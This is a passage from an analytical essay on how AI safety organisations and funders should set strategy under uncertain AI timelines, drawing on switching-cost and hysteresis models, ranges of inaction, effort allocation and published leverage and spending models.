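Cook's short and medium timelines still resemble views people hold. Ord's median of 2038 is close to Cook's medium timelines, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the median of Cook's short timelines. But a funder who learns now that AGI is coming in 2027 has about one year to act, rather than the five they would have had in 2022. A new spending schedule can achieve less in one year, so Cook's 20% gain from moving to short timelines is probably too high for a funder today.

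Funding has also changed. Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders had $4 billion for reducing AI risk and that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. They named the FTX Foundation as one of the two main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed a few weeks after they published. Spending has since grown, and Coefficient Giving alone expected to make $1 billion of AI safety grants in 2026, a quarter of the model's whole budget.

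This weakens one of Cook's arguments. He thought that people who moved from medium to short timelines would gain more than he had calculated, because the rest of the community was spending too slowly. If the community is now spending much faster, extra money has less effect, and the gain should exceed his calculation by less. Nobody seems to have rerun the calculation with current figures, so its percentages are best treated as a rough guide to which mistakes matter.

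An organisation also has more evidence to wait for than it did in 2022. Cook's appendix covered only time spent thinking, with no new research. Groups such as METR and Epoch AI now regularly measure AI progress, so an organisation can wait for a measurement it knows is coming or pay for its own.

### Whether waiting will settle the question

In Forethought's essay, Ord objects to waiting on the grounds that certainty will come too late to be useful. An organisation in our example would face this problem if it couldn't tell the short world from the long one until the three years were over.

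But evidence can be worth waiting for even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose the organisation at *p* = 0.2 expects a report that will raise *p* to 0.5 with probability 1/4 or lower it to 0.1 with probability 3/4. At 0.5 the organisation would be less certain than before, but quick-payoff work would be worth 2 a year more. The report is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 a year before switching costs, because it could move the organisation past its break-even belief.

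Events in autumn 2026 support both points. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident in their timelines, but twelve weeks later they moved those timelines sharply earlier. A change that large could have reversed the best choice for an organisation near its break-even belief, so waiting those three months would have been valuable.

However, the November evidence did not remove the uncertainty, and Ord was right that certainty would not come early. Even Lifland and colleagues remained unsure whether AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. thezvi thought it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

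Even in hindsight, an organisation that trusted the forecasting model of Lifland and colleagues had good reason not to wait in August, because the result that followed was very unlikely under the model. Still, this was the group's third large change in a year, so its models probably understate how much people can learn in a few months. An organisation that uses a forecaster's model to decide whether to wait should allow for larger surprises than the model does.

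Waiting also has no value if the evidence is already available. If thezvi is right that many people should have changed their minds months before METR's report, those people needed to read what the AI companies had already published instead of waiting.

Cook and Corlouer's model gives a more hopeful picture of late warnings. In one version, after a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend the money it has kept. With six months' warning, in which the funder spends 10% of its money, utility is 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning, in which it spends 20%, utility is 56% higher. These figures are uncertain, partly because a reviewer of the model found that the value of money spent after the alarm seemed to depend on the model's units of money.

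Cook and Corlouer's result conflicts with Ord's claim that only crude responses would be left by the time a late warning arrives. Their model assumes that money can still buy research and influence at the last minute. Ord's view seems more realistic for an organisation that must first hire people or win officials' trust. Late warnings may be more useful to organisations that have prepared for them, and Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders need a plan for the period after the alarm.

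An organisation considering a switch to work that produces results quickly could first wait for Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company planned to publish it "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In the two-year example with *p* = 0.5, waiting a month gives up 2/12, or about 0.17. Evidence that lowered *p* to 1/3 would save the organisation a switching cost of 4 on a pivot that gained nothing. A month's wait is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such evidence is above about 4%, but it may be no higher than that. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he defended the decision to withhold what was driving the acceleration. An analysis by the same company, using much of the same data, will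 probably agree with METR.

The longer an organisation waits, the more confident in the short world it must be for the pivot to be worthwhile. With *H* years left, the pivot is worthwhile only if *H*(12*p* − 4) is more than 4, so *p* must be above 0.50 with two years left, 0.56 with eighteen months and 0.67 with one year. With six months left, even certainty about the short world would not be enough. Another report will nearly always be a month away, and each short wait can seem to make little difference, so an organisation that chooses to wait should set a date on which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

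## Switching costs and the range of beliefs in which to stay put

When an organisation reaches the date it has set for a decision, it has to compare the gain from the new strategy with the cost of switching. Near the break-even belief the gain is small, so even a modest switching cost is a reason to continue the present work. There is therefore a range of beliefs in which staying put is best.

### What a change of strategy costs

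Suppose a programme that trains students becomes a group that advises AI companies on policy. The teachers have to learn how the companies work and whom to talk to, and some will leave because they joined to teach. The funder gave its grant for training and may want the unspent money back. Universities that recommended the programme to their students will hesitate the next time someone asks for their help.

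In our invented example, the switching cost of 4 could break down as follows for an organisation with ten staff at *p* = 0.5, where quick-payoff work is worth 7 a year.

- Staff produce half as much as usual for six months while they retrain, which loses 1.75.
- Two of the ten then leave, and their posts stay empty for six months, which loses 0.7.
- The grant ends before the current students finish, which wastes most of a year's teaching and loses 1.
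- Funders and universities take longer to agree to the next project, which loses 0.55.

Two other losses don't belong in the total. Money spent setting up the programme is gone whether or not the organisation changes strategy. The training the programme would have done in later years is already included in the yearly value of slow-building work, so adding it to the switching cost would count it twice.

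If the organisation waits until the current students finish, the switching cost falls from 4 to 3. Counting gains over two years, this lowers the belief at which it should move from 0.50 to 0.46.

The change may also fail. Suppose the organisation had only an even chance of becoming competent at policy work, and would lose the 4 units and return to teaching if it failed. It should then switch only when *p* is above 0.67.

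### Whether research programmes are easier to stop than to start

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a research programme is harder to start or to stop. Some think stopping is much easier, and conclude that the field should continue research of uncertain value because it may not be able to start again later. Others think stopping is often harder, because people come to earn their living from a programme, especially if only specialists can judge whether it is any good.

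Closing a programme is a real loss because rebuilding its team would take years. Staff in the same programme may also resist closure. Their resistance adds nothing to the loss except the time spent arguing, but it makes the organisation less likely to close the programme when it should. The case for continuing uncertain research depends on programmes being hard to start and easy to stop. If stopping is also hard, an organisation can't justify a doubtful programme by promising to close it later.

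Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms often operate at a loss for long periods and wait to invest until prices are well above their average costs. He explained this as a sensible response to uncertainty and costs that a firm can't recover, so persistence alone doesn't prove that managers are stubborn. Research can be an exception. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm whose research has unpredictable results and found that it may do best to abandon the project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

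### The range of inaction

As we saw, an organisation with *H* years left should move to quick-payoff work when *H*(12*p* − 4) is more than the switching cost *K*. By the same reasoning, it should move back when *H*(4 − 12*p*) > *K*. The two limits are

*p* = 1/3 + *K*/(12*H*) and *p* = 1/3 − *K*/(12*H*).

With *K* = 4 and *H* = 2, the limits are 0.50 and 0.17. Between them is the range of inaction, where the organisation should continue what it is already doing. The table shows how the limits change with the cost and the time left.

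| Invented case | Moves to quick-payoff work above | Moves back below |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, 4 each way | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Two years, 4 to move and 8 to go back | 0.50 | never |
| Two years, 8 to move and 4 to go back | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Two years, 4 to move and 2 to go back | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Four years, 4 each way | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| One year, 4 each way | 0.67 | never |

If going back costs 8, the organisation never returns to slow-building work, because even at *p* = 0 it would gain only 8 over two years. This describes a training programme that is much harder to reopen than to close. The third row represents a programme that is hard to stop. The fourth row is closer to Delaney's view that moving from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse.

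The formula assumes that each decision is the last. If another reading is due in three months, waiting for it has value, which widens the range in which to stay put from 0.17–0.50 to about 0.13–0.61.

### Six readings

Suppose two organisations both start with slow-building work at *p* = 0.25. One changes strategy whenever its belief crosses the break-even point of 1/3. The other stays with its current strategy while its belief is between 0.17 and 0.50. Over eighteen months, both see the readings fast, slow, fast, fast, slow and slow, in that order.

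| Reading | *p* afterwards | Organisation that moves at break-even | Organisation that uses the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 | switches to quick-payoff | stays with slow-building |
| Slow | 0.25 | switches back | stays with slow-building |
| Fast | 0.40 | switches to quick-payoff | stays with slow-building |
| Fast | 0.57 | stays with quick-payoff | switches to quick-payoff |
| Slow | 0.40 | stays with quick-payoff | stays with quick-payoff |
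| Slow | 0.25 | switches back | stays with quick-payoff |

The first organisation switches four times and loses 16 by doing so. The expected value of its work in those eighteen months is only about 10, so it loses more by switching than it produces. The second switches once and loses 4. It does the less valuable kind of work in three of the six quarters, but this loses it only 0.65 in total, because its belief in those quarters is never far from break-even.

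At the end both organisations hold *p* = 0.25, but one does slow-building work and the other does quick-payoff work. Both are right to continue. The second would gain 1 a year by going back, or 2 over two years, which is less than the switching cost of 4. Economists call this dependence of present behaviour on past position hysteresis. Dixit's *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991) describes it as a permanent effect of a temporary shift. Here, two fast readings in a row led the second organisation to switch, and it did not switch back when later readings cancelled them out.

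So we can't infer an organisation's timelines from its work. A group that trains students may have the same timelines as one that advises AI companies.

Following the range does not always give the best result. In this run, an organisation that did slow-building work throughout would have lost only 1.3 and had no switching costs, so the single switch was a mistake in hindsight. The organisation switched at *p* = 0.57, when it could expect to gain 5.7 over two years for a switching cost of 4. If it had also counted the value of waiting for the next reading, its limit would have been 0.61 and it would not have switched.

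### Dixit's model of entry and exit

The limits above depend on an arbitrary two-year window, but a model Dixit published in 1989 does not. In it, the price of a firm's product moves at random. The firm can enter and leave the market as often as it likes, paying one fixed sum to enter and another to leave. Its best policy is a pair of trigger prices. It enters only when the price is above its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price is below its running costs minus interest on the exit cost. Between the triggers, the firm stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it.

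Two conditions determine each trigger. Value matching requires the gain from switching to equal its cost at the trigger. Smooth pasting requires the value of being in the market and the value of being out of it to respond equally to a small change in price at the trigger. If they responded differently, the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later.

We can apply the same conditions to the example. Let *D* = 12*p* − 4 be the yearly advantage of quick-payoff work, and suppose it moves at random with no trend, with a standard deviation of σ over a year. Let *G*(*D*) be how much better off the organisation is if it already does quick-payoff work than if it does slow-building work, counting every future switch. While neither kind of organisation would switch, the yearly advantage and the expected yearly change in *G* must add up to zero, so

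½σ²*G*″ + *D* = 0,

where *G*″ measures how sharply *G* curves. If both directions cost the same, the solution is *G* = *aD* − *D*³/(3σ²) for some constant *a*. Smooth pasting at the upper limit *h* means that *G* is flat there, which gives *a* = *h*²/σ². Value matching means that *G*(*h*) = *K*, so 2*h*³/(3σ²) = *K* and

*h* = (3σ²*K*/2)^(1/3).

This is half the width of the range, in units of the yearly difference in payoff. It leaves out interest, which makes little difference when the switching cost is small.

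With *K* = 4 and a belief that moves by about 0.15 in a typical year, σ is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 and *h* is 2.69. Dividing *h* by 12 gives 0.22 in units of probability, so the range runs from 0.11 to 0.56.

### Why small costs matter so much

The width of the range depends on the cube root of the switching cost, so cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the width. With *K* = 0.5, the range is 0.22 to 0.45. With an eighth of that cost, 0.0625, which equals about four days of work at break-even, the range is still 0.28 to 0.39.

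*A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (2016) explains this as a trade-off in financial trading. An investor who tolerates only small departures from the ideal portfolio trades constantly, while one who tolerates large departures holds the wrong portfolio for longer.

In our example, staying put while the belief is within *h* of break-even loses *h*²/6 from doing the wrong work and σ²*K*/(2*h*) from switching. Both losses are proportional to the time the belief spends near break-even. Their total is smallest at the *h* that Dixit's conditions give, which is proportional to the cube root of *K*. Martin and Schöneborn (2011), in *Mean Reversion Pays, but Costs*, also found that a trader should leave a buffer proportional to the cube root of a small transaction cost.

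The organisation does not need to know the width of the range exactly. If its range is a quarter too wide or too narrow, its losses rise by less than 8%. A range twice as wide as it should be raises losses by two thirds, and one half as wide raises them by about 40%. Having no range at all is the serious mistake. If its belief moves continuously, an organisation that always did the better work might have to switch infinitely often near the break-even point, as *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) notes for a worker choosing between jobs.

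*Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) solves a trading problem that is closer to the choice between two strategies. The trader has a limit on the size of any holding and a signal that predicts the next price change. The best policy is always to hold the maximum, betting on either a rise or a fall, and to reverse completely when the signal passes a threshold. In some cases, when costs are low, the threshold again grows with the cube root of the cost.

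They also explain that trading whenever the expected gain from a position exceeds its cost is correct only at the last opportunity to trade. Before then, this rule ignores the trader's own later decisions, including the chance of having to pay again to reverse the trade.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that moving and going back cost the same. If moving costs 4 and going back costs 8, the range depends only on the average, 6, and under the same conditions runs from 0.08 to 0.59. The higher cost of returning had no effect on the decision to leave under the two-year rule, but here it raises the upper limit, because an organisation that moves may later have to move back. This makes the range a better guide than the two-year rule for a group thinking of closing something that would be hard to reopen.

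The formula also assumes no end date, but the threshold for moving to quick-payoff work rises as transformative AI gets closer. An organisation that believes in the short world should therefore recalculate its range each year.

Constant volatility is the least realistic assumption, because an organisation learning which of two worlds it is in changes its belief fastest when it is unsure. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) gives an equation in which a learner's belief *p* moves at a speed proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it moves less than half as fast at 0.11 as at 1/3. If we solve the example with this changing speed, set to 0.15 a year at break-even, the range becomes about 0.16 to 0.58. An organisation doing quick-payoff work should go back somewhat sooner than the simple formula suggests, because a low belief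 is less likely to recover.

The figure of 0.15 a year is a guess. The example's quarterly readings would move a belief near break-even by about 0.30 a year. At that speed, the formula gives a half-width of 0.35 and a lower limit below zero, so a cost of 4 is too large for the approximation to work. We can still conclude that the range is wide.

### Investment while learning

A firm in Dixit's model knows how prices behave and is uncertain only about where they will go next. An AI safety organisation, however, doesn't know which kind of world it is in. *Investment timing under incomplete information* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, working paper 2003, journal article 2005) studies this kind of uncertainty through an investor who can see a project's current value but not its underlying growth rate. The investor should invest when the value crosses a boundary that depends on their belief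 about the growth rate.

Two investors who see the same value today may therefore act differently because the paths that led to it taught them different things about growth. In our example of hysteresis, by contrast, two organisations hold the same belief but act differently because they were already doing different work. Real organisations can differ for both reasons, so two groups that disagree about strategy should check whether they disagree about timelines before arguing about costs.

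Décamps and colleagues also found that an investor is always better off with an unknown growth rate than with a known one equal to its average, because they can respond to what they learn. But more volatility in the project's value does not always make the option to invest more valuable. One likely reason is that volatility also makes the growth rate harder to learn.

In their model the only choice is when to invest. *Optimal Switching Problems under Partial Information* (2014) instead covers a manager who can switch repeatedly between modes of production but can only infer the state of the economy from its effects. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first paper to combine repeated switching with partial information, and that combination is the closest to the position of an AI safety organisation.

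A new organisation with money but no programme yet faces a different problem. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (2003), also by Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, examines an investor choosing between a small and a large project. At the price where the two are equally good, the investor should choose neither and wait to see which way the price moves. Having an extra project to choose from can be a reason to wait, even if that project looks inferior when judged alone.

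In the example, a new organisation at *p* = 1/3 with two years to work would produce 12 units if it started either kind of work at once. If it sat idle for three months and then chose after one reading, it would produce 12.06 on average. Waiting would be only slightly better because the output lost in the idle quarter would nearly cancel the gain from choosing after the reading. An existing organisation can keep working while it waits.

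### A justified range and an excuse

Any organisation that doesn't want to change can say that its belief is still inside the range. Whether this is true depends on numbers it can write down in advance, so an organisation doing slow-building work should be able to name the belief at which it would switch and the cost that sets this limit. If its belief reaches the limit and the staff then raise the limit without new information about costs, they are not using the range to decide.

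A group's limit also implies a switching cost. Suppose a group in the two-year example says it would move only at *p* = 0.80. At that belief it would gain 2 × 5.6 = 11.2 from moving, so it is claiming that it would lose more than a year of its best possible work by changing. If it estimates its total loss from retraining, departures, grants and trust at 4, the limit is much too high. Waiting for the next reading could justify a limit of 0.61, but not 0.80.

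Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to stay put. The range is wide when beliefs are likely to change, because a switch might soon have to be reversed. An organisation that expects little useful evidence over the next year has less reason to stay put, however unsure it is. If the belief in our example moved by 0.075 a year instead of 0.15, the range would shrink from 0.11–0.56 to 0.19–0.47.

*Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that estimates an unknown quantity, incurs a loss when the estimate it acts on is wrong, and incurs a fixed cost when it changes that estimate. When the switching cost is small, the agent's best policy is to keep its current estimate until new data give one that differs by a certain number of standard errors, which is equivalent to a two-sided significance test. The switching cost determines how strict the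 test should be.

In the model, the agent uses a less strict test when the data are poor. In the simplest case, where the quantity being estimated never changes, the agent's uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and so does the range of beliefs in which it stays put. An organisation that has watched the same measures for years and still requires as large a movement in them before changing strategy as it did at the start should explain why.

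When an organisation's switching cost falls, its response is a good test of whether it was staying put for the reasons it gave. Suppose an organisation doing slow-building work holds *p* = 0.45. Switching to quick-payoff work would gain it 2.8 over two years, so it is right to stay while the switching cost is 4. Then its grant ends, a cohort graduates and two teachers leave for other reasons, and the switching cost drops to 2, which is less than the gain. If the organisation renews the programme without repeating the calculation, the switching cost was probably not its reason for staying.

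The people best placed to estimate switching costs are often those whose jobs depend on the answer. People who think programmes are hard to stop point out that outsiders may be unable to judge the quality of the research. Outsiders can still check whether the organisation's belief about timelines has crossed the limit it wrote down a year earlier, and whether the organisation has since changed that limit.

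## Dividing effort across short and long timelines

An organisation with one line of work can only continue it or switch to another. A large funder, or the AI safety field as a whole, can support several at once and adjust how much effort each gets as beliefs about timelines change.

### Equal returns at the margin

The first teams to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so each extra team adds less than the one before. The field has divided its effort well between short and long timelines if moving a team in either direction would gain nothing. To judge this, we need to estimate the expected value of an extra team on each side, weighting every timeline by its probability and by how much the team could change the outcome if that timeline is correct.

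In our invented example, suppose the field gives a share *x* of its effort to quick-payoff work and the rest to slow-building work, and the output of each grows with the square root of the effort. The total expected value is

(4 + 6*p*)√*x* + (8 − 6*p*)√(1 − *x*).

A little more quick-payoff work adds value at the rate (4 + 6*p*)/(2√*x*), and a little more slow-building work adds it at the rate (8 − 6*p*)/(2√(1 − *x*)). The two rates are equal when

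*x* = (4 + 6*p*)² / [(4 + 6*p*)² + (8 − 6*p*)²].

The table compares this with two other assumptions. Under constant returns, output is proportional to effort. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount, and the best share is (4 + 6*p)/12.

| *p* | Quick-payoff share, constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% | 46% |
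| 1/3 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 66% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 88% | 73% |

With diminishing returns, a field that gives short timelines a probability of *p* = 0.25 should put over 40% of its effort into quick-payoff work, even though slow-building work is better on average at that probability. Doing both kinds of work matters more than getting the exact shares right. At *p* = 0.5 with square-root returns, the best division is worth 8.6, an even split 8.5, and quick-payoff work alone 7.

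A small organisation has to take the rest of the field's choices as given. Suppose its *p* is 0.5, but the field already puts 80% of its effort into quick-payoff work. An extra unit of quick-payoff work then adds 3.9, and an extra unit of slow-building work adds 5.6. The organisation should do slow-building work even though its *p* is well above the break-even point of 1/3, which assumes extra effort is equally productive in both lines.

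Leverage multiplies the odds of the short world in the same way as a likelihood ratio. Suppose any given piece of work does three times as much good in the short world as the table of payoffs shows. A field at *p* = 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3, but should divide its effort as if they were 1 to 1. Under square-root returns, the share of effort going to quick-payoff work rises from 42% to 66%, although the field's estimate of *p* has not changed.

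### Forethought's estimates of leverage

An estimate of leverage can therefore matter as much as a forecast, but far fewer people have tried to make one. In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compared three worlds, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They distinguished two ways of doing good:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one.
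- Trajectory impact is the improvement in a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Reducing risk by one percentage point does more good if the future it protects is likely to go well, but people who compare timelines often ask only where they could reduce risk the most. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability in the table assumes that there has been no takeover and that the conditions above it hold.

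| Condition | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains control of nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
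| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor explained how she reached her top row. In the 2027 world, she gave the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gained one. She gave China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. She expected the American coup risk to fall to 7% by 2045, but China's chance of a decisive lead to rise to 50%.

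Taylor and MacAskill both rated the 2035 world highest, at 1.29 and 1.54 times the value of the 2027 world respectively. If the two dates are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by about 30–50% more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. If someone thinks 2035 is twice as likely, it has to reduce the risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

Taylor and MacAskill advise people who can do direct work now to focus on shorter timelines than funders should. They think experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly reduce risk by the extra 30–50% in the 2027 world. They tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, to focus on 2045. They expect a takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, and they could not tell which timelines make it easier to improve what follows.

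Most of the 2035 world's advantage over the 2027 world comes from the two lower rows of probabilities, which are also the least certain. Taylor called her figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill said he was particularly unsure about the last row. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 she gives. The authors had first expected the future to be best on long timelines, and they warned that repeating the exercise on another day could easily make short timelines look best.

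This warning is serious for someone who has to pick one world, but less so for someone dividing a budget. Suppose a funder gives the three worlds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% (invented figures), can reduce risk equally well in each, and faces logarithmic returns. It should give each world a share proportional to that world's probability times the value of its future. Taylor's figures give shares of about 30%, 50% and 20%, and MacAskill's about 25%, 50% and 25%. Their values for the future differ by a factor of three to five, but only the ratios between worlds affect the division. If Taylor swapped her values for 2027 and 2035, the shares would become about 40%, 40% and 20%. Her ranking of those two worlds would reverse, but only about a tenth of the budget would move.

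### Why an extra year of work may count for more in one world

Other estimates of leverage start from how many people will be working on the problem. If timelines are short, few people will have had time to join the field, so each person makes up more of the total effort. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done. One more unit of work then adds a chance inversely proportional to the total. If a problem will receive ten times as much work by the time it matters, an extra unit adds a tenth as much.

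Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"), using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought that "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later", that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the "soon" problem, and that the "later" problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on the less likely "soon" scenario was about three times as valuable as direct work on "later".

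He then made the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work in future. If a field grows exponentially, a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase when the solution is needed, whenever that is. The comparison then depends on how much work each field has already done, not on the total future work. His colleagues' median guess was that the "later" problem had received three times as much work. The ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on "later" was about 50% more valuable.

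Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better. His inputs were very uncertain. In the first model, direct work on "soon" is about a tenth as valuable as work on "later" if we use the lowest estimate of every quantity, and about 150 times as valuable if we use the highest. Forecasts have moved towards "soon" since 2015. Ord's median in his essay *Broad timelines* is 2038, three years after Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends. If the two periods were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, work on "soon" would be 15 times as valuable as work on "later" in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second.

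Work for short timelines may also be easier to target. In his comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt argued that less will have changed if timelines are short, so people can design their work for AI systems, companies and governments they already know. He also thinks people plan more concretely for events a few years away, and that short timelines are riskier, so most kinds of work can do more good in them.

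Whether more risk means more leverage depends on how the chance of success responds to effort. Suppose it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, so that effort helps little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again once the problem is almost solved. If the chance of success is *Q*, a little more effort raises it in proportion to *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is 0.25 at *Q* = 0.5 but only about 0.05 at *Q* = 0.05 or 0.95.

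Someone who thinks the long world is 95% safe and the short world 50% safe should therefore focus on the short world, where extra effort does about five times as much. But someone who gives the short world a 5% chance of success and the long world 50% should focus on the long world, which then has the same fivefold advantage. People in AI safety call this second strategy "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games for planning around the few cards that could still save a bad hand.

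The S-shaped curve also conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic one, on which a neglected problem is always a good place for one more researcher. On an S-shaped curve, a problem can be so neglected that one more researcher makes almost no difference. People can therefore agree that few others will be working on safety if AI arrives in 2027 and still disagree about whether to join them.

### Which kinds of work to do early

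Leverage also depends on the kind of work and when people do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that a year of work on a distant risk is usually worth more when done later, because of what he called nearsightedness. A researcher who starts decades early may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or solve something that others would have solved anyway.

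He gave four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting, which means finding out what the field should be doing, is more useful the sooner the field can change direction.
- Training and better organisation pay off over all the years that remain.
- Growth lets work done now produce more work later, through investment, fundraising or recruiting.
- Some research has serial depth, which means that it consists of stages that people can't do in parallel. Ord was least sure of this reason, because business examples suggested a delay of a couple of years at most.

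Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on course setting, training and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that growth or course setting was worth ten times as much.

This advice relied on having a lot of time. When Ord wrote, surveys of experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. A community that grows by 25% a year takes about ten years to become ten times as large, and one that grows by 10% a year takes 24. In three years, the first would only about double and the second would grow by about a third. Growth is therefore a strong reason to recruit early in the long world of our example, but a weak one in the short world. Nearsightedness also matters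 less in the short world, because researchers can already see many of the problems they face.

Ord added a note to his essay after Cotton-Barratt pointed out the hedging argument to him. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked directly on the problem, so some direct work should begin sooner than the rest of the essay suggests.

Ord's older argument is currently most useful for deciding what to do within the long-timeline share of the field's work. He thought that building up money, political influence and supporters early was safer than doing specialist research early, because those resources can be redirected when the problem becomes clearer. An organisation preparing for 2040 might therefore train people in broad skills rather than in the weaknesses of today's models.

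### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

So far we have divided a fixed amount of effort. A funder can also save, which makes next year's budget larger but leaves less for the present. Cook and Corlouer treated this as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that finds the best path for something a person can adjust continuously. Their single funder chooses at every moment how much to spend on safety research, *x*, how much on influence over AI development, *y*, and how much to keep. With the inputs they thought best, its money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change as follows:

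- *M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*. Savings grow at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.
- *R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*. Doubling research spending raises the year's output by only 23%, and about 3% of past research goes out of date each year.
- *I*′ = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*. Existing influence makes new influence easier to win, but half of it fades within 2.8 years. The factor *c* falls over time as more groups compete for the same influence, until it costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

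In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness when it arrives. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives then, and discounts the result by 2% a year. The funder wants the highest total over all dates.

Mathematicians solve such a problem by working out how much the final total would rise if the funder had slightly more of each stock at a given moment. On the best path, an extra dollar adds the same amount to the final total whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. This extends the rule of equal marginal returns to saving as a third use of money.

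The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the result is than if the funder always spent 2% on research and 2% on influence. The three levels of difficulty correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance that things would have gone well if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
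|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% (38% better) | about 18% (18% better) | about 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | about 30% (39% better) | about 12% (15% better) | about 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | about 35% (12% better) | about 8% (6% better) | about 5% (2% better) |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending at every level of difficulty. If AGI is near, a harder problem also calls for faster spending, because the funder has only a few years to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is far away, a harder problem calls for slower spending, probably because savings grow while influence fades, so the funder does better to build up a larger sum first.

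In the hard cases, the best schedule improves little on steady spending, probably because the funder still stays on the flat part of the curve for a long time. A few of the published figures are inconsistent. Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5% for the hard 2050 case, and in their discussion they put the gain in the medium 2040 case at around 30%, twice the figure in their table.

Cook and Corlouer also asked when a funder should bet on the less likely timeline. A funder who expects AGI by about 2030 should rarely save its money for a later arrival. Saving makes sense only if the funder has little chance of success at first but could reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades, and if the discount rate is low. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should sometimes spend heavily at once in case it comes early, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence will soon fade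 or become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought the early bet deserved more study, because funders can make it only now.

The model gives some support to the square-root returns we assumed in the example. Half the starting money yields 69% of the original result and one and a half times the money yields 122%, both close to what a square root would give. The match is worse for large changes. Ten times the money yields only 2.1 times the result, whereas a square root would give 3.2.

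In the capacity version of the model, the funder can let its capacity (skills, people and trust) grow or use some of it up in urgent work. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use up to about 3% of its capacity a year, and with a median of 2030 it should use 5–10%. The model's timeline curve gave very little probability to the next few years, so someone who thinks AGI could arrive within two years should use capacity faster at first than these figures suggest.

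### Keeping money for a fire alarm

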